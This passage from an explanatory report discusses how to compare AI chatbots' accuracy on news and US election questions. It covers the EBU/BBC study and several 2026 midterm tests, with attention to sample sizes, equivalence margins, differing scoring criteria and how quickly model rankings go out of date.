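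Two vendors can also be statistically different and still equivalent. Suppose the gap is 2.5 points, with an interval from about 0.6 to 4.4 points. In a single comparison, the gap is significant because the interval excludes zero, but the vendors are equivalent because the whole interval is within the 5-point margin. The auditor can conclude that one vendor is slightly better, by an amount they had decided in advance was too small to matter.

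Luettgau and colleagues allow a claim of equivalence when two credible (Bayesian) intervals overlap fully. This is a poor rule without an equivalence margin, because two very small audits could both give intervals from 0% to 30%.

### Four assistants and 22 broadcasters

The EBU and BBC study of news assistants is close to a matched design. In late May and early June 2025, the broadcasters put the same 30 core questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and journalists rated 2,709 answers. They found a significant problem in 76% of Gemini's answers, 37% of Copilot's, 36% of ChatGPT's and 30% of Perplexity's.

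With about 680 answers per assistant, chance is very unlikely to explain Gemini's result. Copilot's and ChatGPT's results are indistinguishable. Perplexity's 6-point lead over ChatGPT is about 2.4 standard errors if every answer is independent, but with only 30 core questions, it's uncertain whether the lead would hold for other news questions.

Gemini's ranking also depends on the criteria. It had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while no other assistant exceeded 24%. The questions began with a request such as "Use DW sources where possible", so the test may have emphasized sourcing more than ordinary use does. The study supports the claim that Gemini handled these broadcasters' material worst in that period, but the overall rates do not show that it got the most facts wrong. Excluding refusals made little difference here, because the assistants refused only 17 of 3,113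 questions.

The study repeated earlier BBC research. When only the BBC's own answers were compared, the share with significant problems fell from 51% to 37%. But the broadcasters had also adapted the method for an international study and chosen free versions "this time", so the fall may not be entirely due to better assistants.

### The tests before the 2026 midterms

Several groups, including ISD and States United, tested chatbots before the November 2026 US elections and got very different results. The company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) gives Forum AI's results for election questions. Gardner's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) reports that Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG)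 took its questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and sent them to seven AI services.

| Study | Period | Questions | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States United | January and February | Basic voter questions, three states | Any verifiable false claim | 0% |
| Forum AI, in Bloomberg Government | Published in May | Election news | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| ISD, in de la Fuente and colleagues | June | Voting rules, ten higher-risk states, in English | Outdated or inaccurate | 12% |
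| IFPG, in Gardner | October | Voting logistics | Outdated or inaccurate on a stated fact | 13.9% |
| IFPG, in Gardner | October | All questions | At least one clear factual error | 5.1% |

The rates of 12% in June and 13.9% in October can't establish a trend or stability because the questions, chatbots and scorers were different. Rates also depend on what counts as a failure. Forum AI's election answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources 90% of the time, but only about 36% contained a factual error.

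States United's finding of zero errors in its later round also needs careful interpretation. The earlier round covered three questions in six states, while the later one covered more questions in three states. The later round had 402 answers but only about 33 different questions. If we cautiously count questions rather than answers, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 9% on the error rate for questions of this kind. Many of the answers were also only lists of links, with no text that could be wrong. A fairer measure of improvement would use only the questions and states that both rounds covered.

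ISD's design is the strongest of the four for comparing vendors, because all models received the same prompts in the same month. In English, GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers to 89% of the 150 ordinary voter questions and Gemini 3.5 Flash to 84%. Grok, Sonnet and DeepSeek scored between 63% and 66%. By Wang's rule of thumb, the gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini is about two standard errors, which is too small to separate them after correcting for ten pairwise comparisons. The 18-point gap between Gemini and Grok is more than four standard errors. The data therefore support sorting the models into two tiers, but not ranking them within each tier. Muse Spark's 61% would put it in the lower tier if Meta's results were comparable. Seven of the 15 questions for each state were the same in every state, so the true standard errors are probably somewhat larger.

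IFPG found bigger differences. Gardner reports that roughly a third of Claude's answers about voting contained wrong or outdated information, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. The summary gives no sample size or interval for these rates, and the full methodology was due in November. On a set of questions asked in English and Spanish, 32% of the Spanish answers were a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the English ones. A ranking would also need those shares for each service.

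Three of the studies, by Forum AI, ISD and IFPG, found that ChatGPT was more accurate than Claude. Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics* gives Forum AI's accuracy scores as 91.1% for ChatGPT and 58.9% for Claude. The same ranking across different questions and months is better evidence than any single rate, but it applies only to particular versions of both products in 2026.

### Why a ranking needs a date

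Around February 2, 2026, during States United's second round, Google's AI began answering many election questions with only a list of links. Before the change, 55.6% of its answers mentioned a state's official election website, compared with 39.4% of ChatGPT's. None of the links-only answers did, so Google's AI fell behind ChatGPT on the measure States United considered most important. It briefly returned to written summaries on some later days. All 79 answers from a Google account with a history of election-skeptic browsing came after the change, so the researchers could not separate the effect of the account from the effect of the new format.

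Even without such a visible change, a ranking becomes outdated quickly. Chauvin and colleagues, testing through APIs, measured 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint a year. At that rate, in a comparison of six services, one would change about every ten weeks. ISD tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 in June, and by September Vasilyev was testing Sonnet 5. Full Fact has a better basis for a comparison tied to specific dates because it asked its questions every day for ten weeks and plans further assessments over the next year.

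A published ranking should give the first and last day of collection, the model names that the services displayed and any change during that period. "Vendor A made fewer errors than vendor B from March 8 to 14" remains true after the next update, while "vendor A is more accurate" may not.
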